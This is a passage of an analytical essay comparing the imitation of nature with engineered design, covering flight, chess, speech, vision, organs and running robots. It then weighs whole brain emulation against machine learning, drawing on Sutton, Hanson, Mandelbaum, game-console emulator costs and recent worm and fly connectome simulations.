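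A transformer has to learn from data some of what a convolutional network has built in. In the original experiments, transformers trained only on ImageNet did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after training on 300 million images they did better. Gokce and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored networks on likeness to the brain. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with brain-inspired feedback loops, scored well after very little training, when transformers scored badly. With more training the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake it.

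Some researchers have instead made trained networks more like the cortex. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of several convolutional networks with a fixed simulation of V1. It had filters matched to recordings from monkeys, separate simple and complex cells, and random noise like that of real neurons. They wanted the networks to fail less often on blurred photographs and on ones that an attacker had altered too slightly for a person to notice. On a combined test of such images, the modified networks outperformed the originals by 18 per cent, but they were slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs. They beat the best existing defences, which used special training instead of biology, by only 3 per cent.

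Vision supports premise 1 if we judge by accuracy and take HMAX as the imitation. It gives little support to the idea that engineers succeed by ignoring nature, because AlexNet, which won in 2012, used a design borrowed from biology, and the borrowing was most useful when data and computing power were scarce. The training requirements are harder to compare. HMAX needed few labelled images and little computation, while AlexNet depended on a million hand-labelled photographs, so AlexNet performed better but was not easier to train.

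## Whether the four cases are a fair sample

People mention flight, chess, speech and vision because they are famous, so the four are not a random sample from the history of engineering. Flight and chess became famous partly because the winning design was so unlike the biological original. Premise 2 relies on such cases being a fair guide, so it needs some support beyond these four.

### Counting only the winners

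Histories of technology mostly record what worked, as the biologist Steven Vogel observed in *When Success Fails*. He collected machines that ran well but failed as businesses. John Fitch's steamboat of 1790, whose paddles moved rather like a duck's legs, reportedly reached 12 kilometres an hour. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's railway of 1847, which resembled nothing in nature, used pumps along the line to draw air out of a pipe and pull the trains. Vogel thought it far-fetched to blame imitation for any of the failures on his list. Designs that don't imitate nature fail too, so a list of failed imitations means little without a matching list of those failures.

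Counting only successes can be misleading. Suppose inventors try 100 imitations and 900 free designs, and 5 per cent of each kind succeed. The successes would then be 5 imitations and 45 free designs, so nine out of ten would be free designs even though both kinds were equally likely to succeed.

Successful imitations can also go uncounted because people stop thinking of them as imitations. Factory-made vitamin C is chemically identical to the vitamin C in an orange, but hardly anyone cites it as a success for copying nature. Factories copy the molecule, though not the way the plant makes it. Other choices of cases give the opposite impression. Zimmer (2025), in the *New York Times*, lists inventions that drew on nature, such as Velcro, but such a list also leaves out failures.

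The four cases are also not independent tests. Chess, speech and vision all belong to the history of computing, and the winning approach in each benefited as computing power became cheaper. That fall in price could explain all three results.

Vogel's *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003) gives a more general reason to expect imitation to lose. Natural selection has no foresight, can rarely move an innovation from one lineage to another, changes designs only in small steps, and has to use whatever materials are at hand. As far as anyone knows, no organism contains a metallic material, and none has a wheel and axle big enough to see. Someone who copies an organism closely also copies the results of these limits. Vogel judged that close imitation "has had no glorious history", though he still recommended studying organisms for ideas. His argument supports premise 2 better than another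 anecdote would, because it doesn't depend on which cases people remember.

### Christiano's comparison of artefacts with nature

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to put numbers on the gap between engineering and evolution. In a short, informal document he compared artefacts with their natural counterparts, mostly by asking how much energy or mass each needs for a given level of performance. These are some of his estimates:

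| Artefact | Natural counterpart | Measure | Artefact's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidneys | Energy use | About 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 10–100 times worse |
| Light sensor | Eye | Performance for a given power | 1,000–10,000 times worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Efficiency | Better |
| Solar panel | Plant | Time to repay its own cost in energy | About 10,000 times worse |

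The two results for solar panels show how much the comparison with nature depends on the measure. Panels convert sunlight a little more efficiently than plants do. To estimate how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it, Christiano took a price of $1 per watt of capacity and converted it into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, each watt of capacity costs as much as 20 kilowatt-hours, which it would generate in 20,000 hours of sun, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, 8,000 times faster. But most of a panel's price covers things other than energy, and Christiano warned that his conversion might exaggerate nature's lead by up to ten times.

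He concluded that human artefacts are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts, with a further gap of 100 to 10,000 times in manufacturing cost. He wanted a more representative sample but found it hard to say what that would mean, and he had little confidence in his figures for the cost of building organs.

Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine uses 340 times as much power as the kidneys, but the gap falls to about 30 times when a measurement replaces his guess about the kidneys. He assumed that the machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for 10 hours a week, which he averaged to about 170 watts around the clock. He guessed that the kidneys use 0.5 watts because they make up about 0.5 per cent of the body's mass and the whole body uses about 80 watts. But according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resting energy expenditure and kidney disease*, the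 kidneys account for 0.4 per cent of body weight and about 7 per cent of the energy a resting body uses. Seven per cent of 80 watts is 5.6 watts, about a thirtieth of the machine's average.

More recent figures for dialysis machines give a similar result. Kotanko, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Allo-Hemodialysis* that a four-hour session uses 7 to 16 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The *Renal Association Clinical Practice Guideline on Haemodialysis* recommends at least 12 hours a week, over three sessions, for most patients with little kidney function left. Three four-hour sessions use 21 to 48 kilowatt-hours, which averages 125 to 286 watts over the week, or about 22 to 51 times what the kidneys use.

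Even the corrected figure compares dialysis with organs that do more. Kidneys also help regulate hormones and metabolism, and *Residual Kidney Function in Hemodialysis* describes dialysis as far from a true replacement for them. A machine that did everything kidneys do would presumably need more energy.

Some critics doubt that a typical gap exists. Evolution and engineers search for designs in different ways, and there is no obvious reason why engineers should trail by a similar factor in hearts, eyes and computers. To defend a constant gap, someone would have to choose the measures in advance, add many more cases, and check whether the gap was equally uniform in 1950 or 2000. It would also help to have a theory of why the gap is constant. One suggestion is that both processes may be so far from the best possible designs that the results depend mainly on how much searching each has done.

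Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used this comparison to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Its forecasters compared evolved systems with designed ones, and AI programs with animals, and settled on ten times as much computing power as the brain.

Even a reliable figure would be the wrong one for premise 2, because it would compare machines with nature, as the albatross figures do, and not with imitations of nature. A dialysis machine does only part of what a kidney does. Kidneys filter large amounts of water out of the blood and then reclaim 98 to 99 per cent of it through tiny tubules. No dialysis machine on the market imitates the tubules, according to *Transportable, portable, wearable and (partially) implantable haemodialysis systems*, which is one reason the treatment needs so much water. The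 useful comparison would be with a machine that did imitate them, but there is no commercial one to compare.

### Where biology did better

Some medicines are cheaper to make with living cells than by chemical synthesis. Insulin is a protein, a chain of amino acids in an exact order. Chemists first synthesised it in the 1960s, but the process was far too laborious for mass production. Since the 1980s manufacturers have put the human insulin gene into bacteria or yeast, which make the protein.

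Vogel considered the same method for spider silk, which is also a protein. He thought people were not good at assembling protein chains by the gram, let alone the ton, and that taking over an organism's protein-making machinery might be worthwhile if buyers needed little silk or would pay a high price. Otherwise, he suggested designing a substitute that factories could make more easily. The method suits insulin better because patients need only tiny doses and must have insulin or something very close to it. Someone who wants a strong fibre can choose among many.

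Kidney transplants are another case in which the natural version does better. *Achievements and challenges in bioartificial kidney development*, a 2010 review, calls their survival advantage over artificial kidneys evident, though this is partly because doctors select healthier patients for transplants. Many people depend on dialysis because donors are scarce. In 2012 the active waiting list was 2.7 times the supply of donor kidneys, according to *Analytical and Finite Element Modeling of Nanomembranes for Miniaturized, Continuous Hemodialysis*.

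Kotanko and colleagues propose using a healthy volunteer's kidneys in place of most of the dialysis machine. The patient's blood would flow along one side of a membrane and the volunteer's along the other. Waste would cross the membrane, and the volunteer's kidneys would remove it. They have tried this only in computer models, bench tests and pigs. In the model, an adult needed six four-hour sessions a week to reach the usual target.

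The evidence on hearts is more mixed. *The Total Artificial Heart* describes the BiVACOR, a titanium pump with a magnetically suspended spinning disc. The pump does the heart's job by a quite different mechanism, although it varies its speed to create a pulse. One patient in Australia lived with it for 100 days before receiving a donor heart. But *Durable Mechanical Circulatory Support versus Organ Transplantation* reported in 2015 that outcomes with mechanical pumps, many of which assist a failing heart without replacing it, were rapidly approaching those of transplants.

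Insulin production and organ transplants are weak evidence for imitation because both use real biological parts. Drug companies make insulin in living cells, which come with their machinery already built and reproduce themselves, and surgeons transplant real kidneys. A brain emulation would run on computers instead of living tissue, so it would not have these advantages.

Legged robots imitate animals at least in using legs, and some copy an animal's build more closely. Cars outperform animals on roads, but engineers still build legged robots for stairs and broken ground, where wheels often get stuck and the design borrowed from animals works better.

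Robots nevertheless run much worse than the animals they borrow from. *A review on locomotion robophysics* (2016) noted that robots usually did poorly among trees and rubble. In 2024 Samuel Burden and colleagues compared animals and robots in the five subsystems that matter for running: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. They found that the engineered parts equal or surpass the biological ones with few exceptions, according to their abstract as quoted in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) found that the motors in small robots delivered on average 340 per cent more power for their weight than biological muscle, though motors can sustain peak output only briefly before overheating.

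*Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024) concludes that animals owe their advantage to how their parts work together. Burden allows for exceptions, such as energy supply. A runner would go about ten times as far on an animal's metabolism as on petrol, and nearly a hundred times as far as on batteries, but only if it could not refuel on the way. He also mentions a parasitic wasp that loses more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures and can still fly and find hosts. Better parts do help to some extent. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) finds that the peak performance of most four-legged robots rises roughly in line with the capability of their motors, although the fastest robots remain well below animal speeds.

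If Burden is right, a designer who borrows one feature of an animal may get little of the benefit. That is some reason to copy animals more closely, but nobody has built a close enough copy to test whether it would run better.

### Neural networks against symbolic AI

Neural networks are the hardest case to classify. They began as simplified models of the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as units that are either on or off, and showed that networks of them could carry out logical operations. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting its connections.

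Then, in 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons had severe limits. A single unit with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, switches on if

w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> > θ

where w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are weights and θ is a threshold. Suppose the unit should switch on when exactly one input is 1 and the other is 0. Then w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> must each be greater than θ, and θ must be at least 0 so that the unit stays off when both inputs are 0. It follows that w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. An extra layer solves the problem, but researchers did not yet have a widely known way to train one.

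For much of the next two decades, most AI researchers preferred symbolic programs, which apply hand-written rules to facts. Neural networks regained popularity with backpropagation in the 1980s, and in the 2010s they overtook the alternatives in vision, speech and translation.

Some people count the success of neural networks as a win for imitation. Symbolic programmers mostly ignored neurons, as the slogan about aeroplanes recommends, and their programs lost to networks of neuron-like units that learn by changing their connections.

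Others credit general methods with more computing power. In a talk, the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche (2017) attributed the success of neural networks to more data, faster computers and better statistical techniques. He added that people had changed their measure of success without much noticing, since programs could now be good enough to sell while falling short of AI's original ambitions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in an interview quoted by Willison (2025), says he is very hesitant to take inspiration from brains because they came from a very different process. He calls language models "ghosts" and suggests, in a line quoted by Hua, that they may be related to animals as planes are to birds.

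The two readings are compatible. Rosenblatt's basic idea was half a century old when networks took over, so resembling neurons was not enough. But computing power alone doesn't explain why networks gained more from it than symbolic programs did. A network can learn from more data by adjusting its weights, whereas people have to write each new rule of a symbolic program by hand. The early researchers borrowed from the brain a form of program that could use the extra power when it came.

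Symbolic AI also involved imitation. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed their General Problem Solver partly to follow the steps people reported when they solved puzzles aloud. Like Botvinnik's Pioneer, it imitated a description of thinking. The contest between symbolic AI and neural networks was therefore partly between ideas taken from introspection and ideas taken from neurons, and neither side tried to copy the mechanism of an actual brain.

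### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The best-known general explanation of these results is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps in the short term, but progress later levels off. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of almost unlimited computation.

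Sutton's reason is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as though the amount available were fixed. Suppose built-in knowledge makes a program as good as a general one with ten times the computing power, but prevents it from using any more. If a given budget buys twice as much power every two years, the general program will catch up in under seven years.

Some of Sutton's history is inaccurate. Harpy, which won DARPA's speech competition in 1976, relied on hand-written rules and needed less computation than Hearsay-II, but Sutton writes that statistical methods that did much more computation beat those built on human knowledge. His account fits the following decades better. He also says that modern vision networks keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but those are exactly the features the networks borrowed from the visual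 cortex. Since he chose prominent examples that fit his pattern, his essay can't show how often the pattern fails.

Sutton warns against "building in how we think we think". This warning applies to Pioneer and Hearsay-II, but less clearly to a design based on measurements of tissue.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human effort had only moved elsewhere. People design a network's layout, assemble and label its training data, and adapt chips to run it. He also thought that making a network learn what convolution builds in would make training vastly more expensive. He cited a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. He argued that a person would not make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can judge colours in different light. He wanted comparisons to include everything each solution requires,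 including human ingenuity and electricity.

Brooks was too pessimistic about some of this. Vision transformers later did without most of the convolutional layout and, when trained on enough images, outperformed networks that had it. He also called the rising cost of training unsustainable, but developers went on to spend far more and got much more capable models. He is still right that a machine-learning system that needs less expert knowledge is not necessarily cheaper, because its developers may have paid for data and computation instead.

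Researchers also disagree about whether language models illustrate Sutton's lesson. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) writes that Sutton's essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among people who build these models, and that they assume their models follow it. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, instead aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people, according to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Karpathy replies that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has already provided much of what they would otherwise have to learn, as Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

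### What a fair survey would need

The four cases support premise 2 only weakly, and adding more would help only if they were a fair sample. AI Impacts once planned a survey that would have been a good start. Its researchers listed problems that both evolution and engineers have faced, including pumping blood, detecting light, storing energy and sticking to surfaces. They planned to record how well the best natural and engineered solutions to each problem performed, and how the engineered ones had improved over time.

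To test premise 2, the researchers would also have to include the closest imitation built for each problem, and say whether it copied the mechanism or only borrowed a principle. They would need records of failed projects of both kinds and their funding, since an imitation may do worse only because few people worked on it. They would have to report the costs of development, manufacture and operation separately. They should also choose the problems and measures before looking at the results, and avoid counting chess, speech and vision as three independent pieces of evidence.

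Burden's account of the running study suggests how much work this would take. Two of his colleagues set out in 2014 to produce a data sheet comparing animals and robots on every known measure. They narrowed the project to five subsystems and recruited a specialist for each. When the paper came out ten years later, it rated overall running performance only in broad categories. The team had found no adequate measure of agility or robustness, and they did not want to embarrass colleagues by ranking their robots.

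## How brain emulation differs from earlier imitation of nature

Brain emulation differs from most of the imitations that lost to engineered designs in chess, speech and vision, though Premise 3 likens it to the flapping machine and machine learning to the aeroplane. Those imitations mostly began with a theory of how the original worked. Botvinnik started from a theory of how masters choose moves, Hearsay-II was based on a theory of how people listen, and HMAX was a theory of the visual cortex written as a program. Emulation would copy a finished brain part by part. Its builders would need good theories of neurons and synapses, but no theory of how these together produce a mind.

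None of the four cases tested this way of copying. Even ornithopter makers designed their own wings and joints rather than reproducing the muscles and nerves of a particular bird. The production of human insulin comes closer. Manufacturers could use the human gene without knowing why that sequence of amino acids makes a working hormone, because living cells already read genes. Emulation has no ready-made equivalent of the cell to read its data, so its builders would have to write one.

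The closest thing to a direct test of brain emulation is the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring researchers mapped in 1986. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced simulation of the worm, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements but has fixed connections and does not represent any individual worm. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm's roughly 300 neurons for forty years without producing a faithful copy, which is good evidence that wiring alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence against emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, because nobody has had all the other data they ask for.

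### Hanson's argument from old software

Robin Hanson gives the best-known argument that copying without understanding could work. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan (Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*), he compares a brain to an old computer running a program that somebody wants on a new one. Set out as premises, his reasoning goes like this:

1. People can move old software to a new computer without understanding it. They write an emulator, a program that makes the new computer behave like the old one.
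2. A brain's job is to process signals. Each cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out.
3. To reproduce a signal processor, engineers need to match only the properties that carry the signals, and the way each part turns inputs into outputs.
4. Within roughly a century, computers will be cheap enough, brain scans detailed enough, and models of every type of brain cell accurate enough.

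Conclusion: engineers will be able to move the "software" of a particular brain to a computer without knowing how it thinks.

Nobody disputes premise 1 for computers, but the journalist Timothy Lee objected that it holds only because people designed them. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), he argued that a computer has a specification, which shows programmers which details an emulator must reproduce and which it can ignore. A brain has none, so he saw no reason to think anyone could ever make a working copy in software.

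Hanson's answer in *Signal Mappers Decouple* is now premise 3. In a passage that Lee quotes in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011), he says a system's relevant properties are "typically a tiny fraction of its physical degrees of freedom". As evidence, he points out that 200,000 people then had artificial ears, and that none of these devices contained a detailed simulation of a real ear.

Cochlear implants show that a few signals can be enough for many users to follow speech. An implant stimulates the auditory nerve at around 12 to 22 points, where a healthy ear uses thousands of hair cells. But the designers chose those signals with the help of a theory of hearing, and they were replacing an organ whose output they could measure. The implant is functional engineering, and it doesn't show that anyone could pick out the important signals deep inside a brain.

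The economist Bryan Caplan attacked premise 2 on Econlib (2012), calling Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors "eccentric tautologies". If we define a mind as whatever processes the signals, then a copy of that processing is a mind by definition, and no evidence could count against it. This is a reasonable objection about what emulations would be, but it matters less to a customer who wants only the output.

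Hanson has also argued that emulations would probably arrive before other human-level AI. In an undated talk on his book *The Age of Em*, he says he asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how much of the distance to human abilities the field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, compared with roughly a century for emulation.

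By the time GPT-3, an early large language model, was making news, he favored emulation less strongly. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?* he estimated that human-level AI would arrive around 2150 and guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. In 2026 the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, hosted his talk on the subject, *The Age of EM*.

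That ranking now looks doubtful, because AI has advanced much faster than the researchers' answers implied. djbinder expects AI with general human-level abilities within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. In a passage djbinder quotes, Schons guesses that the first human brain emulation might come in the late 2040s, but allows for a further 20 to 50 years. Even if Hanson is wrong about the order, he could still be right that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it.

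### Where the complexity lies

Tyler thinks brain emulation is not comparable to software emulation. People write a software emulator only when the program is complicated and the machine it runs on is simple enough to imitate. He argues that a brain's large-scale structure mostly arises as small parts organise themselves in response to their surroundings. Most of the complexity is therefore in the parts and the environment, and the emulator would have to reproduce the parts. He adds that the brain's hardware and software are "muddled together", with no natural split between them.

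The first of these points looks wrong if we measure by stored information. djbinder estimates that the wiring of one brain comes to about two million gigabytes. The human genome, which guides the growth of every type of brain cell, has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or less than one gigabyte. By this measure, the "program" contains far more information than the "machine". It also doesn't matter how the wiring grew, since a scan would record the result.

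But a short genome can produce a brain that is very hard to model. The genome can be short because it doesn't have to describe how the cell's chemistry works, whereas the builders of an emulator would have to work out that chemistry or find a simpler substitute. The comparison of sizes shows that a brain holds plenty worth copying, but not that an emulator would be easy to write.

Tyler also points out that running a program leaves a computer's processor unchanged, whereas a brain changes its own connections as it works. This is harder to answer, because the builders need the rules for those changes as well as a record of the connections at one moment.

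### Mandelbaum's doubts

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum concludes in *Everything and More* (2022) that a copy of the brain's wiring would leave out much of a person's psychology. A wiring map omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how neurons behave. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can also make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring.

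This is a good objection to copying only the wiring, but Hanson also asks for chemical detail and a model of every kind of cell. Laboratories can already record some of the chemistry. According to djbinder, they can swell tissue in a gel and label four to six kinds of protein in one round of imaging, or up to 20 over several rounds.

Mandelbaum answers that copying the brain in finer detail undermines the reason supporters like emulation, which is that they would not have to understand the whole brain. Each finer level, from wiring to chemistry to single molecules, adds to what the scan has to record and what the builders have to know. He thinks the project would be unfeasible even in the fairly long term if they had to copy every molecule.

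Supporters of emulation, by contrast, argue that the brain tolerates a good deal of chemical error, because people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with their neurotransmitters. Both sides may be right about different things. djbinder suggests that moment-to-moment signalling is robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, but that the rules for learning are delicate. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, for example. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore start as a recognisable person and gradually become less like them, much as people can change under long-term drug use.

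Mandelbaum also doubts that an emulation would be conscious. He considers three theories of consciousness. In the first, a mental state is conscious when the person has another thought about it. In the second, it is conscious when many parts of the mind can use it. Software could in principle meet either condition. In the third, the biological theory, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of neurons, so a program on ordinary chips might not be conscious.

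The philosopher Ned Block supports the biological theory with an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can name three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then picks, but only three or four in total when asked to name as many as possible from the whole display. Block infers that they consciously saw all 12, which is more than the rest of the mind could use. Other philosophers dispute this reading. Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the biological theory, but he thinks nobody has ruled it out.

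He argues that consciousness could matter even to someone who wants only useful work from an emulation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires and therefore no reason to do anything.

This step is doubtful. A model that reproduces everything that causes a brain to act will also act, whether or not it feels anything. If it sits idle, the builders have left out something that affects behaviour. Language models, too, write programs and answer questions, although nobody has settled whether they feel anything. Mandelbaum could reply that developers gave those models their tasks, and that nobody would know how to give tasks to a copied brain they did not understand. But this problem of control arises only if the copying has already gone wrong.

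### Brain-inspired AI along the way

Research on emulation might also help engineered AI before it produces an emulation. Researchers will obtain the necessary scans and cell models piece by piece over many years, and an AI developer may be able to use one piece without the others. In vision, engineers were using the Neocognitron's layout long before anyone could model a whole visual cortex. Some people who worry about AI safety oppose work on emulation because they expect partial results to speed up AI without ever yielding an emulated person.

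Machine learning could blur the distinction between brain emulation and engineered design. Kording and colleagues would use it to predict how real tissue behaves, but a developer with too few measurements might instead adjust the missing parts until the whole system did something useful. The result could sell well, but it might resemble a human for half a minute and then diverge, because its way of learning came from training and not from a brain.

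Some kinds of emulation research would help AI developers more than others. As Hanson emphasizes, a laboratory can copy a wiring diagram without finding any principle in it, and the map of the worm's nervous system has had little influence on AI. Discoveries about how neurons learn, which emulation requires, are more likely to help. But AI developers have made most of their recent progress without new findings about the brain, so they may not need the help.

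### What accurate emulation of a games console costs

Emulators of old games consoles provide figures for Hanson's comparison. *Accuracy takes power* (Ars Technica, 2011), by the programmer of the Super Nintendo (SNES) emulator bsnes, lists the PC processor speeds that various emulators need to run games at full speed. The table compares these speeds with the speed of each console's main processor.

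| Emulator | Console | Console's processor | PC processor needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesticle | Nintendo (NES) | 1.79 MHz | 25 MHz | 14 |
| Nestopia | Nintendo (NES) | 1.79 MHz | 800 MHz | about 450 |
| Nintendulator | Nintendo (NES) | 1.79 MHz | 1,600 MHz | about 890 |
| bsnes | Super Nintendo | up to 3.58 MHz | 2,000–3,000 MHz | about 560–840 |
| UltraHLE | Nintendo 64 | 93.75 MHz | 350 MHz | about 4 |

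The ratios are only a rough guide to computing work, because a PC does more per clock cycle than a console did, and the emulator also has to reproduce the functions of the console's separate graphics and sound chips.

Most of the computing power an emulator needs goes toward accuracy. A programmer's rule of thumb is that making an emulator twice as accurate makes it about twice as slow. By that rule, the 120-fold increase from an early emulator at 25 MHz to an accurate one at 3,000 MHz represents about seven doublings of accuracy.

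Most games don't need this, and many appear to run normally even when the timing is off by up to 20 per cent. But the exceptions can be hard to spot. The SNES game *Speedy Gonzales*, which takes two to three hours and has no way to save, seems fine until stage 6-1, where the player has to press a switch and the game freezes unless the emulator reproduces a rare quirk of the hardware. Leaving out behaviour that matters to a dozen games at most would have made bsnes about four times as fast.

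UltraHLE needed so little computing power because it avoided much of the emulation. It recognised common routines in a game and ran PC code that did the same job. This worked for only some games, and its programmers had to know what the routines were for. Programmers can go further and convert the game itself. They can recompile it, which translates its instructions into instructions for the new computer once, in advance, or they can rewrite it in new code that plays the same. Volunteers reconstructed readable code for *Super Mario 64* from the original cartridge's instructions, and a version that runs directly on PCs followed in 2020.

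The SNES ran its games on a 3.58 MHz processor with a few helper chips, so a PC running a converted game, and doing only the game's own work, might need tens of megahertz. That is a guess from the hardware, not a measurement, but it would mean the converted game needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power that the same game needs on bsnes.

Conversion takes less computing power to run but requires new development work for every game. An accurate emulator takes a lot of computing power and development work. OSNews reported that the programmer of bsnes had spent 15 years on it and still hadn't finished the timing of the video chips. But once an emulator works, it can play well over a thousand games. If djbinder is right, the rules of neurons would likewise work for every scan.

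If brains are like consoles, an emulation would need much more computing power than software written for the same task, and its builders would struggle to tell which details they could safely drop. But the resemblance is limited, because games can depend on exact timing, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom require a brain emulation to be accurate only to within the brain's own noise. The ratios in the table therefore can't predict how much computing power a brain emulation would need.

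The comparison also understates one difficulty of brain emulation. The programmer of bsnes could check every difference by running the game on a real SNES, but a laboratory can't test how a brain behaves after slicing it up. djbinder estimates that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, so a short test could miss its faults, just as playing only the first hours of *Speedy Gonzales* can miss an emulator's faults.

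Video game emulators were useful even though they needed a lot of computing power. Accurate ones became practical as PCs got faster, and people who wanted to play a particular game could not get the same thing from a different game that needed less computing power.

### Whether machine learning is the aeroplane

Hanson writes that programmers can reproduce old software either by guessing how it works and writing a new version or by emulating the machine it ran on. He estimated that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries, assuming the first method, with people slowly accumulating better software. Developers of language models used a third method, training networks to predict human writing without working out how brains had produced it. So machine learning also lets people copy what they don't understand, which Hanson had treated as the special advantage of emulation.

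A language model borrows a principle from the brain, the network of adjustable connections, and then learns much of what it does from human output. This second kind of imitation copies what people produce, but not necessarily how they produce it. The aeroplane has no equivalent. The Wrights watched buzzards to learn how they balance, but they did not fit a machine to thousands of hours of recorded bird flight.

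In a passage quoted by lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*, Karpathy describes language models as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* recounts that he was responding to Sutton's objection that the models build on finite and biased human data. Karpathy accepts that people have thoroughly shaped the models. In a longer extract on MarketNews, he says developers might gradually make the models more like animals, but the models might also become even less like them.

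Machine learning is a stronger competitor to brain emulation than the analogy with flight suggests, because it can learn from human output. Tyler conceded that an emulation would start out already educated, but replied that a machine could also learn quickly if its training data were on the internet. This turned out to be true of language models. People had written most of the text for other reasons, so developers got much of what human brains had learned without scanning any brains.

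A brain scan might capture what writing leaves out because people can't put it into words, such as much of a chess master's skill. But in any field where a computer can check the results, developers can also train a program by practice, as they did with AlphaZero.

Premise 3 therefore holds only loosely. The failures of Pioneer, Hearsay-II and HMAX are little evidence about emulation, which doesn't need a theory of how the whole brain works. A program trained on human writing is also not much like an aeroplane. Kokotajlo's point about flight still applies, because the builders of an emulation would have to keep, and pay to run, every detail they can't show is unnecessary. Apart from the precedents, machine learning is also ahead because it already does useful work, while nobody has yet emulated a worm.

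## What emulation and machine learning cost in 2026

We can assess the claim that machine learning will undercut brain emulation by comparing their costs directly, without relying on analogies with aeroplanes or chess. Researchers have published rough estimates of what an emulation would cost to develop, make and run. The comparison here covers only capability targets.

### Development: worm, fly, fish and mouse

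Emulation is at an early stage even for very small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten dimensions, and no model did well on all ten.

Worm emulation mainly lacks data on how the neurons behave. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons of an immobilised worm for a few minutes, and fewer than a third in a crawling worm, whose head swings nearly twice its own width every second. The wiring map can't supply this data. In one experiment, researchers switched on single neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not flow as predicted from the map, because worm neurons also communicate through chemicals that act outside the synapses.

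Work on the fruit fly is further along. In September 2026, researchers published the map used in the video-game demonstrations. It is the first finished map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord), according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. Correcting the map took 44 person-years, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. Within two days of publication, a graduate student had used the map to steer a fly around the video game *Minecraft*, with help only from the language model GPT-6 Astra.

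A demonstration can look more lifelike than the model behind it. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company connected the simulated fly brain of Shiu and colleagues to an existing model of a fly's body. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used only a few of them and set by hand how strongly each should affect movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, moved the legs. The virtual fly doesn't learn, and what it sees has little effect on what it does.

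Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington then connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's leg muscles, and the combination walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's nervous system can drive six legs once a network has been trained to link them, a walking virtual fly is weak evidence that the fly's own wiring produces the walking. Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, accepted that the company's fly is not a full copy.

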